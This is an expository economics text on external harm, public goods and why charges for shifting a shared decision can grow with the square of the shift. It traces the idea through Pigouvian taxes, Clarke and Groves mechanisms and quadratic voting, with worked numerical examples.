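# Quadratic Charges for External Harm in Collective Decisions: Pigouvian Pricing, Groves Mechanisms and Quadratic Voting

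## Public goods, external harm and intensity of preference

Groups often have to make one choice for all their members. A town has one central park of one size, a country has one tax code, and people who share an office share its temperature. Members want different things, some badly and some hardly at all, and anyone who changes the common choice changes it for everybody. Economists have designed several rules that make people pay for that effect. In one family of rules, the payment grows with the square of how far a person moves the choice, so moving it twice as far costs four times as much. Such charges appear in the theory of pollution, in schemes for deciding how much of a shared good to buy, and in quadratic voting, where people may cast as many votes as they like and pay the square of the number. The reasoning behind them starts from two older ideas in economics, external harm and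 public goods.

### Paying for harm to others

An externality is a cost or benefit of a person's choice that falls on others and not on the chooser. Pollution is the standard harmful example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the beneficial example of a honey producer whose bees pollinate the neighbours' trees, whether or not the neighbours buy honey.

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou distinguished an investment's private net product, its yield to the investor, from its social net product, its yield to everyone. Investors look at the private product, so where the two differ, self-interest leads to too much of some activities and too little of others. A lighthouse serves ships that pay no toll. A landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the farm next door, and a factory in a residential area spoils the sites around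 it. Contracts cannot correct this because the people who suffer or benefit are not parties to them, so Pigou proposed that the state use "bounties and taxes". He cited the special taxes that most countries put on alcohol and the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that motorists wore out.

Such a tax should equal the harm that each extra unit of the activity does to others. Suppose a factory can run for up to five hours at night. The first hour earns it 50, the second 40, then 30, 20 and 10, and each hour of noise does the neighbours 25 of harm in lost sleep. Without the tax, the factory runs all five hours, earning 150 while the neighbours lose 125. With a tax of 25 an hour, it stops after three hours, because the fourth would earn 20 and be taxed 25. Its earnings before tax fall to 120, the neighbours' loss falls to 75, and the combined gain rises from 25 to 45.

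Suppose a chooser picks a quantity *x* that brings a private benefit *B*(*x*) and does others a harm *H*(*x*). A self-interested chooser goes on until the last unit adds no benefit, *B*′(*x*) = 0. The best quantity for everyone together is where the last unit adds as much benefit as harm, *B*′(*x*) = *H*′(*x*). A Pigouvian charge leads the chooser to pick that quantity by making them pay, at the margin, for the harm they do to others. Only the rate on the last unit matters for the decision. The authorities could give the factory a fixed refund every month and it would still stop after three hours, provided the refund did not depend on how long it ran.

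Harm can also run in both directions. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if a factory owner pays a tax equal to the damage from smoke, nearby residents should also pay a tax equal to the extra cost that their presence imposes on the owner. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, amend this proposal so that each resident pays only the cost added by their own presence, which is usually very small when there are many residents. In their view, efficiency in all such cases requires every participant to pay the marginal cost of their own conduct.

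Pigou did not think that taxes and bounties would always be enough. Where many people's choices affect one another, as in a growing town, he wanted an authority to plan the whole. He compared an unplanned town to a picture in which a different artist paints each square inch. But such an authority has to know what everyone wants and how strongly they want it.

### Goods that everyone gets at the same level

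A public good is something everyone in a group gets at the same level, such as a park, a law or a joint decision. Textbooks usually define it as non-rival, meaning that one person's enjoyment takes nothing from another's, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it. If Bob pays for a streetlight, his neighbour Sally can walk home under it too. Nobody can opt out, a corollary that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws out and the point that matters most for shared decisions. Citizens who would like half as much national defence get the same amount as everyone else. So a public good need not be good for everyone, and a playground may be a nuisance to the childless couple next door.

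The economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern form in a 1954 article. Critics immediately objected that most of what governments provide, such as hospitals and highways, does not fit his model because users get in each other's way. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson conceded the point and called his model a polar case, with most real services falling between pure public and pure private goods. The polar case is still the useful one here because a yes-or-no decision that binds a whole group is very close to it.

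Samuelson's condition for the right amount of a public good differs from the rule for ordinary goods in one respect. A loaf feeds one household, so a baker should bake another loaf if some one buyer values it above its cost. A street lamp lights the way for the whole street, so the figure to set against its cost is the sum of what all the residents would give for it:

MB₁(*G*) + MB₂(*G*) + … + MBₙ(*G*) = MC(*G*)

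Here *G* is the amount of the public good, MBᵢ is the benefit that one more unit brings to person *i*, and MC is the cost of that unit. Suppose a street lamp costs 90 and three neighbours would pay at most 40, 35 and 25 for it. The benefits total 100, so the lamp is worth having, although none of the three would buy it alone. If a second lamp at the same price would be worth 30, 25 and 15 to them, the total is only 70, so they should stop at one.

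It is hard to get people to pay for a public good, even when it is worth more to them than it costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100 and the station costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays for it all, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and the station never goes on air. Economists use the term "free riding" for enjoying a good while leaving its cost to others.

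A government with the power to tax can force Bob and Sally to pay, but it still has to learn whether the station is worth 150 to them. Samuelson doubted that anyone would tell it. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) reproduces his sentence that it is in everyone's selfish interest "to give false signals" and feign less interest in the good than they have. Someone who does this with a public good still gets it if others are honest enough to pay for it, whereas a shopper who feigns indifference to bread goes without. In *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* (1955), Samuelson described his result as the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to reach the best outcome. He held that this outcome existed and that the problem was how to find it.

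People have a reason to report too little if their tax rises with the value they report, and are tempted to report too much if reporting is free. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, observe that someone who would pay $10 for a project might as well claim $20 or $100 when nobody will collect the money. They make the same criticism of surveys in which government agencies ask people to put a price on clean air or an unspoiled view, because nothing rewards a truthful or even a careful answer.

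People free ride less than the theory predicts. In a typical experiment, ten students get €10 each and decide in private how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally. If everyone gives everything, each goes home with €20, but a lone holdout among nine full contributors gets €28. The theory therefore predicts that nobody contributes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total contributions usually come to between 40 and 60 per cent of the best possible amount, then fall as the group repeats the game. This is evidence against pure selfishness, but contributions still fall well short of the best amount. The experimenter also fixes what the pot is worth to each player, so these games measure willingness to give. They don't test whether people would honestly report a value that only they know, which was Samuelson's worry.

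According to Tideman and Plassmann, his verdict persuaded many economists that there was no point in looking for a remedy.

### What a ballot leaves out

Most groups give each member one vote instead of asking for valuations. This avoids the exaggeration problem because a ballot doesn't record how much a member cares, but it also leaves members no way to report this truthfully.

Suppose three people would each gain 30 from a proposal and a fourth would lose 100. The proposal passes by three votes to one, and the group as a whole is worse off by 10. If the fourth person's loss were 80 instead, the vote would be the same, but the group would be better off by 10. A majority vote doesn't record intensity of preference, which is how much each person cares about the outcome. Requiring unanimity doesn't solve this, since the fourth person could block the proposal whether the loss was 100 or 5.

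Majorities can also block worthwhile projects. Posner and Weyl imagine a town where 10,000 people value a new park at $100 each and 11,000 people would each pay $2 to avoid it. The majority rejects the park, and the town forgoes a net gain of $978,000. Majority rule can leave everyone worse off even when people take turns losing. In another of their examples, each project gives 100 to each of two people and costs a third person 300. If each person is the loser once in three rounds, everyone gains 200 and loses 300, even though a majority supported every project.

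Suppose that in the group of four, one of the three supporters is ill and cannot vote, and that a tie defeats the proposal. One person has voted for it and one against when Ann, the remaining supporter, casts the deciding vote in favor. The proposal brings 30 to each of the three supporters and costs the opponent 100, so Ann gains 30 while the others lose 40 on net. She pays nothing for that loss, so voting is in her narrow self-interest. If she had to pay the 40, she would not vote for the proposal. She is in the same position as the factory at night. A vote has an externality because it can impose an outcome on people who did not choose it.

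The same calculation applies to the park. If 10,000 opponents have voted and the result is tied, one more opponent who votes saves $2 and costs the rest of the town $978,002.

In a large electorate, one vote rarely decides the outcome. The expected harm from a vote is therefore the harm it would do if it were decisive, multiplied by the chance that it is. That chance may be tiny, but voting also takes very little effort, and a voter with $2 at stake has the same single ballot as a voter with $100 at stake.

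### The standard behind the sums

All of these examples add up gains and losses across people, which requires some assumptions. They measure gains and losses by willingness to pay, so a loss of 100 means that the person would pay up to 100 to avoid it. Regulators already use this measure when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. Posner and Weyl give the example of asthmatics, a small minority who would pay a great deal for clean air. They would lose a majority vote on pollution, but a regulator who adds up willingness to pay will set a stricter limit because of them.

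A further assumption keeps the sums simple. Preferences are quasilinear if a person's gain from an outcome can be stated in money and does not depend on how much money the person has. Person *i*'s wellbeing is then

*u*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ(*x*) + *m*ᵢ

where *x* is the shared decision, *v*ᵢ(*x*) is what that decision is worth to the person, and *m*ᵢ is the money the person has left. A payment from one member to another lowers one *m* and raises another by the same amount, so it drops out of the total. What remains is the sum of the *v*ᵢ(*x*), and the group can ask which decision makes that sum largest without first settling who pays whom. Samuelson did not allow himself this convenience. As Hammond explains, each person's valuation of the public good in his model shifts with the distribution of wellbeing, and so he needed an ethical judgement about distribution before he could name a best outcome. Quasilinearity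 is a fair approximation for a street lamp and a poor one for a decision that could cost someone their house.

With these assumptions, a decision is efficient if it has the largest total willingness to pay, counting losses as negative. In the vote of three against one, the person who would lose 100 could offer the other three 33 each to drop the proposal. Each of them would prefer 33 to the 30 they would gain from it, and the person who pays 99 would be 1 better off than if it passed. A bargain of this kind is possible whenever a decision is inefficient. Four people might agree on one, but eleven thousand would not, because each person it protects has a reason to let the others pay.

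Many philosophers and some economists reject the efficiency standard, or accept it only as one consideration among several. If the opponent's loss is 80, the proposal is efficient, but the opponent ends up 80 worse off unless someone compensates them, which the standard does not require. People can also want things that are bad for them, or want things out of ignorance. Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so the preferences of the rich count for more, and Posner and Weyl grant that a big benefit to the wealthiest people might not make up for even a slight loss to the poorest. Still, the case for quadratic charges starts from efficiency, and it is easiest to judge on those terms first, before considering what they leave out.

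Under Pigou's rule, a payment must equal the marginal harm to others. A flat charge of 25 an hour was enough for the factory because each hour did the neighbours the same damage. But when a person presses a group for a bigger park, or casts more and more votes on one side of a question, each further step may harm the others more than the last. Lalley and Weyl argue in *Quadratic voting* that only a quadratic cost makes the price of one more vote rise in proportion to the votes already bought, and that an efficient outcome requires this. How much should a person pay for changing a shared decision, and why would that payment be quadratic?

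## Why the harm can grow with the square of the choice

When one person pushes a shared decision away from what suits everyone else, the first small step barely harms the others, and each further step harms them more than the last. Suppose ten people share an office with one thermostat. Nine of them are together best off at 20 degrees, while the tenth, Ben, likes it warmer. The marginal harm to the nine, meaning the harm per degree from a slight further rise, is zero at 20 degrees and climbs by 4 with each degree, so it is 4 at 21 degrees, 8 at 22 and 12 at 23.

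On a graph of marginal harm against the rise in temperature, these figures lie on a straight line that starts from zero. The total harm from a given rise is the area under the line up to that point. For a rise of 2 degrees, this is a triangle 2 wide and 8 high, with an area of 8. For a rise of 4 degrees, the triangle is 4 wide and 16 high, with an area of 32. Doubling the rise doubles both the width and the height, so it quadruples the harm.

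In symbols, let *q* be the level of the shared choice and *q*₀ the level at which the others' joint welfare *W* peaks. Let *b* be the curvature, which is the rate at which their marginal harm rises as the level moves away from the peak. Then

*W*(*q*) = *W*(*q*₀) − (*b*/2)(*q* − *q*₀)²

Someone who moves the level from *q*₀ by *x* does (*b*/2)*x*² of harm to the others, and the marginal harm is *bx*. In the office, *b* is 4, so the harm is 2*x*².

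Suppose *x* extra degrees are worth 12*x* − *x*² to Ben and do 2*x*² of harm to his colleagues. If warmth is free, he turns the dial up by 6 degrees, gains 36 and harms his colleagues by 72. If he has to pay the full 2*x*², he stops at 2 degrees, where his marginal benefit equals his marginal charge (12 − 2*x* = 4*x*). He gains 20 and pays 8. Since his marginal charge equals his colleagues' marginal harm, his marginal benefit and theirs add up to zero at that point, which is Samuelson's condition for a good that costs nothing to produce. A charge merely proportional to the harm would not be enough here, since at half the price Ben would go up by 3 degrees. Lalley and Weyl show that proportionality is enough when people buy votes.

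The nine may prefer different levels. Suppose person *i* has a favourite level *q*ᵢ and loses (*b*ᵢ/2)(*q* − *q*ᵢ)² at level *q*. The total loss is again a square, plus a constant that Ben cannot affect. It is lowest at the average of the favourite levels, weighted by the *b*ᵢ, and its curvature is the sum of the *b*ᵢ. If some of the nine enjoy a warmer room, their gains offset the others' losses, and Ben pays only for the net loss.

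The same triangle appears in yes-or-no decisions. Tideman and Plassmann consider a large electorate in which people report how much they would pay for their preferred outcome. Each extra dollar a voter reports has about the same tiny chance of changing the result, but the larger the report already is, the larger the opposing surplus that the extra dollar would overturn. The expected cost to other people, which Tideman and Plassmann call "a triangle of lost surplus for others", is therefore proportional to the square of the report.

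### Where the square is exact

The derivation depends on starting at the others' optimum. If the thermostat already stands at 21 when Ben asks for 2 more degrees, the harm to the nine rises from 2 to 18, so his request costs them 16 and not 8. In general, if the level is already a distance *d* past the peak, a further move of *x* costs

*bdx* + (*b*/2)*x*²

The linear term *bdx* appears because the first small move now does harm. If the thermostat starts at 19, *d* is −1, and the nine are as well off at 21 as at 19, because the second degree of the rise cancels the benefit of the first. The net harm is zero, so a charge of 8 would be 8 too high.

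Pollution can break the condition in another way. People who suffer from noise or smoke usually want none of it, and the level cannot go below zero. Their optimum is therefore at the edge of the range, where the first unit may well do harm. In the earlier example, every hour of the factory's night noise, including the first, did 25 of harm, so the total rose in proportion to the number of hours.

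In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) gives the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. One steer destroys 1 ton a year, two destroy 3, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10. The *n*th steer destroys *n* tons, so the total is *n*²/2 + *n*/2, which has both a quadratic and a linear term. Coase attached no importance to this pattern. He wrote that marginal damage depends on whether the cattle follow one another or roam side by side, and on whether a bigger herd is more restless. A fence costs $9 a year and the crop sells for $1 a ton, so with four or more steers it is cheaper to build the fence than to lose the crop, which caps the harm at $9 a year.

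For other smooth welfare curves, the square approximates the harm near the peak. The harm from a move of *x* is −½*W*″(*q*₀)*x*² plus terms in *x*³ and higher powers. There is no term in *x* because the slope of *W* is zero at the peak. If the true harm in the office were 2*x*² + *x*³/2, the squared term would account for 2 of the 2.5 lost at one degree, but 32 of the 64 lost at four. The approximation fails even near the peak if the curve has a sharp point there. For example, if the nine lose 5 for each degree above or below 20, the harm is proportional to the move, however small it is.

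### Flat taxes and rising ones

Textbook taxes on pollution are usually flat. In an example from CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, banana plantations pollute the water and harm fishermen. Without a tax, the plantations grow 80,000 tons, but the efficient amount is 38,000. At the efficient amount, the $400 price of another ton equals the $295 it costs the growers plus the $105 of harm it does, so a tax of $105 a ton leads them to stop there. To find this rate, the government must already know the efficient quantity, which depends on the growers' costs as well as the harm.

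Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, propose setting the tax bill equal to the total harm at each level of emissions, so if harm rises with the square of emissions, the bill does too. They were answering the view, which they trace to a 1974 article by the economist Martin Weitzman, that either a tax or a legal limit might be the better instrument. Weitzman's result depends on the tax being flat. He found that if the government cannot observe a firm's costs, a flat tax does better than a limit when the firm's marginal cost of cutting pollution is steeper than marginal harm, and a limit does better in the opposite case.

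Suppose a firm emits *e* and does *e*²/2 of harm. The government doesn't know whether the firm's gain is 12*e* − *e*²/2 or 24*e* − *e*²/2, and thinks the two equally likely. The efficient emissions are 6 in the first case and 12 in the second. The best flat tax is 9 a unit, and the firm responds by emitting 3 or 15. The best limit is 9, and the firm emits 9 either way. In this example, both the tax and the limit miss the efficient level by 3 units in each case, which loses 9 in net benefit. If the government instead charges the firm *e*²/2, the full harm, the firm emits the efficient amount in both cases. The government needs to know only the harm, because the firm knows its own gains.

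Kaplow and Shavell found little in the literature to justify the restriction to flat rates. One graduate textbook mentions "considerable administrative difficulties" but does not identify them. Kaplow and Shavell reply that a firm can look up its bill in a table, as people do for income tax. They add that a legal limit is itself a very uneven tax, zero up to the limit and prohibitive beyond it. They reach the same conclusion when the harm is uncertain, with the bill set equal to the expected harm. This is the best the government can do as long as the harm and the firm's costs are unrelated. They think the two are usually unrelated, since how a pollutant affects the body has little to do with the technology for reducing it.

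McKitrick (2024), in *Second-Best Optimal Emission Pricing*, cites a 1975 result by Agnar Sandmo that governments should adjust an emission tax for the marginal social cost of the tax system. Making injurers liable for harm after it happens would avoid having to estimate it beforehand. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, favours using liability fully and adding a tax only to make up for injurers who might escape a lawsuit.

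### Two polluters

With more than one polluter, a tax on the square of each one's emissions no longer equals the harm. Suppose two factories each gain 12*e* − *e*²/2 from emitting *e*, and their combined emissions *E* cause damage *D*(*E*) = *E*²/2. Each factory would do *e*²/2 of damage if it were alone. The table compares a charge of that amount with three other rules.

| Rule | Each emits | Damage | Gains minus damage | Each pays | Total paid |
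|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 12 | 288 | −144 | 0 | 0 |
| Square of own emissions, *e*²/2 | 6 | 72 | 36 | 18 | 36 |
| Damage added, *D*(*E*) − *D*(*E* without me) | 4 | 32 | 48 | 24 | 48 |
| Flat tax of 8 per unit | 4 | 32 | 48 | 32 | 64 |

The charge on own emissions cuts pollution by half, which is still too little. When each factory emits 6, its last unit earns 6 and adds 6 to its bill. But total emissions are 12, so that unit does 12 of harm. Each factory pays as if the other did not exist. When one factory decides how much to emit, the other's smoke has already moved the air away from the residents' optimum, so the linear term from the thermostat comes back. The damage that factory 1 adds is

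*D*(*e*₁ + *e*₂) − *D*(*e*₂) = *e*₁²/2 + *e*₁*e*₂

The charge on each factory's own emissions leaves out *e*₁*e*₂, and this omission matters more as the number of polluters grows. With eleven such factories, each would still emit 6, although the best amount is 1.

Charging each factory for the damage it adds gives the right marginal rate, *e*₁ + *e*₂, and both factories stop at 4. The Clarke tax uses the same subtraction to charge people the net loss that their reports cause to everyone else. The two factories pay 48 in total, although the damage is only 32. Each factory would cause 8 alone, and the other 16 arises because they pollute together. Each factory's bill includes the whole 16, because the damage would fall by 24 if that factory shut down.

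Collecting exactly the amount of the damage can lead to too much pollution, though it may seem fairer. Suppose the factories split the bill evenly, each paying *E*²/4. An extra unit from one factory then raises its own bill by only half of the harm, so both emit 6, which is too much. Together they pay 72, equal to the damage. The government could instead keep the charge for added damage and return the 16 it collects beyond the damage as fixed refunds. As with the factory at night, these refunds would not change anyone's emissions.

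The flat tax of 8 has the same effect at the margin and raises even more, because it charges 8 for every unit, while the charge for added damage starts at 4 a unit for each factory and rises to 8. The flat tax is simpler, and neither factory has to guess what the other will do, but the government has to know both factories' gains to set the rate. Suppose one factory's gain rises to 18*e* − *e*²/2. Under the charge for added damage, that factory now emits 8 and the other 2. The last unit from each earns 10 and does 10 of harm, as it should. Under a flat tax still set at 8, they emit 10 and 4, and their last units earn 8 but do 14 of harm. Gains minus damage are then 72 instead of 84.

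Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that firms cannot know their marginal rate until everyone has reported emissions. They expect firms to learn to predict it after a few periods, much as firms predict next week's prices for materials. When there are many small polluters, the difference between the two charges nearly disappears. With eleven factories, each would pay 10.5 for its added damage and 11 under the right flat tax.

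They also describe a version with tradeable permits. Each permit has its own usage fee: the first permit's fee equals the marginal harm of the first unit of pollution, the second permit's fee equals that of the second unit, and so on. Firms buy low-fee permits from one another until the fee plus the purchase price is the same for every permit. The last permit in use has a fee equal to the marginal harm, so its purchase price is zero. In the example of two factories, the fees add up to the damage of 32, and the rest of what the factories spend goes to the permits' original holders.

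### Harm in both directions

In all these cases the polluter or the person who wants a change pays. Coase objected to treating harm as something one party does to another, and wrote that the problem is "to avoid the more serious harm." In his example, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door, but silencing the machinery to protect the doctor would harm the confectioner.

Suppose the thermostat starts at Ben's favourite temperature, 26 degrees, and his nine colleagues act together to lower it. Lowering it by *y* degrees does *y*² of harm to Ben. If they have to pay that amount, they stop after 4 degrees, at 22, the same temperature Ben chose when he was paying. Only the payment differs, since the nine pay 16 whereas Ben paid 8. Coase found the same with the cattle. If bargaining costs nothing, the herd is the same size whether the rancher owes the farmer for lost crops or the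 farmer pays the rancher to keep fewer steers.

Bargaining does cost something, though, so it matters what the victims could do to protect themselves. Coase imagined a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. A $90-a-year device would stop the smoke, but the residents could avoid the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. If the factory has to pay a tax of $100, it installs the device, and society spends $90 on a problem that $40 would solve. Under Coase's double tax, which charges both sides, the residents would owe the $90 that their presence costs the factory, so they would move instead.

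The relevant harm is what remains after the victims have adapted as cheaply as they can, plus the cost of adapting. In the example this is $40. With a tax of that amount on the factory alone, the smoke would continue and the residents would be better off moving. William Baumol argued in 1972 that a properly chosen tax on the factory was enough, without a second tax. In *Notes on the Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1988) accepted the logic, but added that he had never recommended the double tax and had only shown what would have to accompany a tax based on damage. He objected that nobody could work out the right amount for Baumol's tax, and called such proposals "the stuff that dreams are made of". The authorities would have to ask residents, and people who might move in later, what damage they would suffer years ahead under many patterns of smoke and what they would do about it.

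Tideman and Plassmann's correction, that each resident should pay only for the cost of their own presence, runs into a difficulty with these figures. Suppose a hundred residents each suffer $1 of damage. If one of them leaves, the damage is still $99, and the factory installs the $90 device anyway. No single resident adds to the factory's cost, so each would pay nothing and stay, although the residents and the factory together would be better off if all the residents left. Here Tideman and Plassmann propose billing the whole community and letting it decide together whether to pay or leave. To make that decision, the residents have to find out how much each of them minds moving.

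Kaplow and Shavell's tax also requires someone to know the harm schedule. Medical research can supply part of it for a pollutant. In the office, the harm depends on the preferences of nine people, and whoever charges Ben needs to learn both the 20 degrees and the rate of 4 from them. The nine have a reason to exaggerate. If they claimed that their marginal harm rose by 10 with each degree, Ben would turn up the heat by only 1 degree, and they would have a cooler room without paying anything.

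## Charging each person the harm their report causes

Ben's nine colleagues could exaggerate for free because their report determined only his bill. In the 1960s and 1970s, the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payment rules that remove this incentive. Everyone reports what each option is worth to them, the group adopts the option with the largest total reported value, and each person's payment depends on the value the others reported for it.

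### From an auction to a shared decision

Vickrey's 1961 article describes a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 100 to one bidder. If the best rival bid is 80, any bid above 80 wins the item at a price of 80, and a lower bid forgoes a gain of 20. If the best rival bid is 120, only a bid above 120 wins, at a loss of 20. Bidding 100 is best in both cases. In the first case, the winner pays 80, which is what the runner-up forgoes by not getting the item.

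Tideman and Plassmann trace how this idea reached public goods. Vickrey had also sketched a version for whole markets, but it ran a deficit and he set it aside. Groves showed in his 1970 dissertation that a team works efficiently if every member receives the full value of the team's output. Clarke applied the principle to public goods in 1971. Groves and Martin Loeb later proposed the same tax without knowing of Clarke's work, and no one connected these lines of research with Vickrey's until 1975.

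### Why the truth is the best report

Let *r*ᵢ(*x*) be the value that person *i* reports for option *x*, and *v*ᵢ(*x*) the true value. The group adopts the *x* with the largest total of reports. A Groves mechanism then pays person *i* the sum of the others' reported values for that option, minus an amount *A*ᵢ that *i*'s own report cannot affect. Person *i* ends up with

*v*ᵢ(*x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *r*ⱼ(*x*) − *A*ᵢ

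Apart from *A*ᵢ, this is the total that the group maximises when *i* reports the truth. A truthful report therefore makes the group adopt the option that leaves *i* best off, so *i* cannot gain by misreporting. The proof takes the others' reports as given, so it holds even if they are lying. However, it only covers one person misreporting alone, and people who coordinate their reports can gain by lying.

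Suppose three neighbours are deciding whether to install a light in their courtyard. It is worth 70 to Dana and 20 to Eli, while Faye, whose bedroom faces the courtyard, would pay 60 to avoid it. The net gain is 30, so they install it. If *A*ᵢ is zero for everyone, Dana pays 40, Eli receives 10 and Faye receives 90. These payments require an outside subsidy of 60, twice the net gain. With *A*ᵢ at zero, the subsidy always equals the net gain times one less than the number of people.

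Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, asked whether this version could be worth its cost. They conservatively counted the whole subsidy as waste and assumed that the government asks only a random sample of people. A bigger sample gives a better estimate of what people want, but the subsidy grows with the square of the sample size, so the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In a simulation where the government has no initial leaning either way, the best sample is about 240 people out of a million and 1,300 out of 100 million. Sampling also strengthens the incentive to be truthful, because one report among 240 is far more likely to affect the decision than one among a million.

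Clarke's version removes the subsidy. It sets *A*ᵢ equal to the largest total that the others could have had without person *i*. The payment, called the Clarke tax, is then the difference between that total and what the others actually get. It is zero unless person *i*'s report is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome.

| Neighbour | Value of the light | Total of the other two | Outcome without this neighbour | Clarke tax |
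|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +70 | −40 | No light | 40 |
| Eli | +20 | +10 | Light | 0 |
| Faye | −60 | +90 | Light | 0 |

Only Dana is pivotal. She pays 40, the net loss to Eli and Faye, which leaves her with a net gain of 30. She would pay the same tax if she reported 500, and she would lose the light if she reported 35. Faye could stop the light by reporting a loss of 100, but she would then be pivotal and would pay 90 to avoid a loss of 60.

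A truthful person never pays more than the change is worth to them, because the group switches from the others' favourite option only if the new option has a higher total value, which means the pivotal person gains more than the others lose. The tax can still be large. Weyl (2013), in *Quadratic Vote Buying*, points out that people need much more money in reserve than they will probably have to pay, and that someone without it will have to understate their value.

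### The tax on a quantity

The neighbours now have to choose how many hours a night, *q*, to leave the light on. Suppose neighbour *i* gets a benefit of

*a*ᵢ*q* − *bq*²/2

where *a*ᵢ is the value of the first moment of light and *b*, the same for everyone and known to all, is the rate at which the value of further light falls. If electricity costs money, *a*ᵢ is what remains after an equal share of the cost. Each neighbour reports only *a*ᵢ. The total benefit of *n* people is largest when *q* equals the average of the *a*ᵢ divided by *b*. Without person *i*, the others would choose *m*ᵢ/*b*, where *m*ᵢ is the mean of their own *a*'s. So person *i* moves the level by

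(*a*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)/(*nb*)

The others' marginal harm rises at the rate (*n* − 1)*b* as the level moves away from their optimum, as it did for Ben's colleagues. The harm is half that rate times the square of the move, which gives a Clarke tax of exactly

(*n* − 1)(*a*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)²/(2*n*²*b*)

The Clarke tax has no linear term because it always measures the move from the others' optimum, wherever the light currently stands.

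If *b* is 1 and the *a*'s are 12, 6 and 3, the light stays on for 7 hours.

| Neighbour | *a*ᵢ | Others' best level | Move caused | Clarke tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 12 | 4.5 | +2.5 | 6.25 |
| Eli | 6 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Faye | 3 | 9 | −2 | 4 |

Everyone is pivotal here because every report moves the level a little. Dana's benefit at 7 hours is 59.5, which leaves her 53.25 after tax. If she claimed 15, the light would stay on for 8 hours and her benefit would rise to 64, but her tax would rise to 12.25, leaving her 51.75.

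The taxes add up to 10.5, out of a total benefit of 73.5. In this quadratic case, the sum of the taxes is always the sample variance of the *a*'s divided by 2*b*, so it depends on how much people disagree and hardly at all on how many people there are. With a hundred people like each neighbour, the taxes would total about 7, while the benefit would grow to 7,350.

### The surplus

Giving Dana's tax of 40 for the courtyard light to Faye, the obvious recipient, would encourage Faye to overstate her loss. If she knew she would get the money, she would report a loss of 89. The total would still be positive, at +1, so the light would still go in, and Dana's tax would rise to 69. Faye would finish 9 ahead instead of 20 behind. Splitting the money equally among the three would weaken this temptation without removing it.

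Martin Bailey suggested in 1997 that each person should receive a share of the surplus that would have arisen without them. Their own report cannot affect this amount. Tideman and Plassmann give the share as (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1)² for *N* people, which is a quarter for the three neighbours. Without Dana, Faye would be pivotal and pay 20, so Dana gets 5. Without Eli, Dana would pay 60, so Eli gets 15. Without Faye, nobody would pay, so Faye gets nothing. The refunds total 20, half of the surplus of 40. In a large group, the refunds come close to the whole surplus, with a little left over or a small deficit.

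No other choice of payments closes the gap in general. In another 1977 article, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that the Groves family contains every rule that always picks the efficient option and makes truth the best report whatever the others do. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, give a short argument for cases where one number, such as *a*ᵢ, describes each person's preferences. If truth is best, a slight exaggeration must bring no gain, so the payment has to change at the rate that cancels the benefit of moving the decision. Any two rules that lead to the same decisions therefore charge the same amount at the margin, and can differ only by a sum that the person's own report does not affect, which is *A*ᵢ. Holmstrom (1979) extended the uniqueness result to any set of possible preferences that is smoothly connected.

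So only the *A*ᵢ can still be chosen, and in most cases no choice of them makes the payments add up to zero. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that in a broad class of problems, any rule that nobody can manipulate falls short of the full optimum virtually everywhere. The full optimum requires the group to pick the right option without losing money.

The quadratic example is an exception. Groves and Loeb found that three or more people with these preferences can balance the budget exactly. The taxes on the three neighbours add up to the squared differences between each pair of *a*'s, divided by 12. Each neighbour has no influence over the difference between the other two, so the group can pay them that part without giving anyone a reason to misreport. Dana receives (6 − 3)²/12, which is 0.75, Eli receives 6.75 and Faye receives 3. The total is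 10.5, which equals the taxes raised. Two people could not do this, since there would be no third person to pay. Laffont and Maskin proved that two people can never balance the budget under fairly general conditions. They also found that balance fails for larger groups if people differ in how fast their benefit falls off instead of where it starts, and in several other families of preferences. They conjectured that the quadratic family is the only interesting one in which balance is possible.

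### The square returns as an average

In a yes-or-no choice, once a report is large enough to change the outcome, making it larger does not raise the Clarke tax. Dana would pay 40 whether she reported 41 or 4,000. But people usually report before they know what the others have reported, and the harm they can expect to cause is again a triangle, which grows with the square of their report.

Suppose Eli knows only that the others' net total is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1,000 against a proposal and 1,000 in favour. The density *f*, which is the probability per unit of money, is then 1/2000. If he reports 100 in favour, he changes the outcome when the others' total is between 0 and 100 against, which has a probability of 5 per cent. The harm to the others in those cases averages 50, so the expected harm is 2.5. If he reports 200, the probability is 10 per cent and the average harm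 is 100, so the expected harm is 10. In general, for a report of *X* and a flat density near zero,

expected harm = ∫₀ˣ *z f* d*z* = *fX*²/2

Suppose the group always charges Eli this amount, instead of a Clarke tax that might be zero or 90. If the proposal is worth *V* to him, reporting *X* raises his expected gain by *fVX*. After the charge, he keeps *fVX* − *fX*²/2, which is largest when *X* equals *V*. If his true value is 100, he nets 2.5 by reporting 100, about 1.9 by reporting 50 and nothing by reporting 200.

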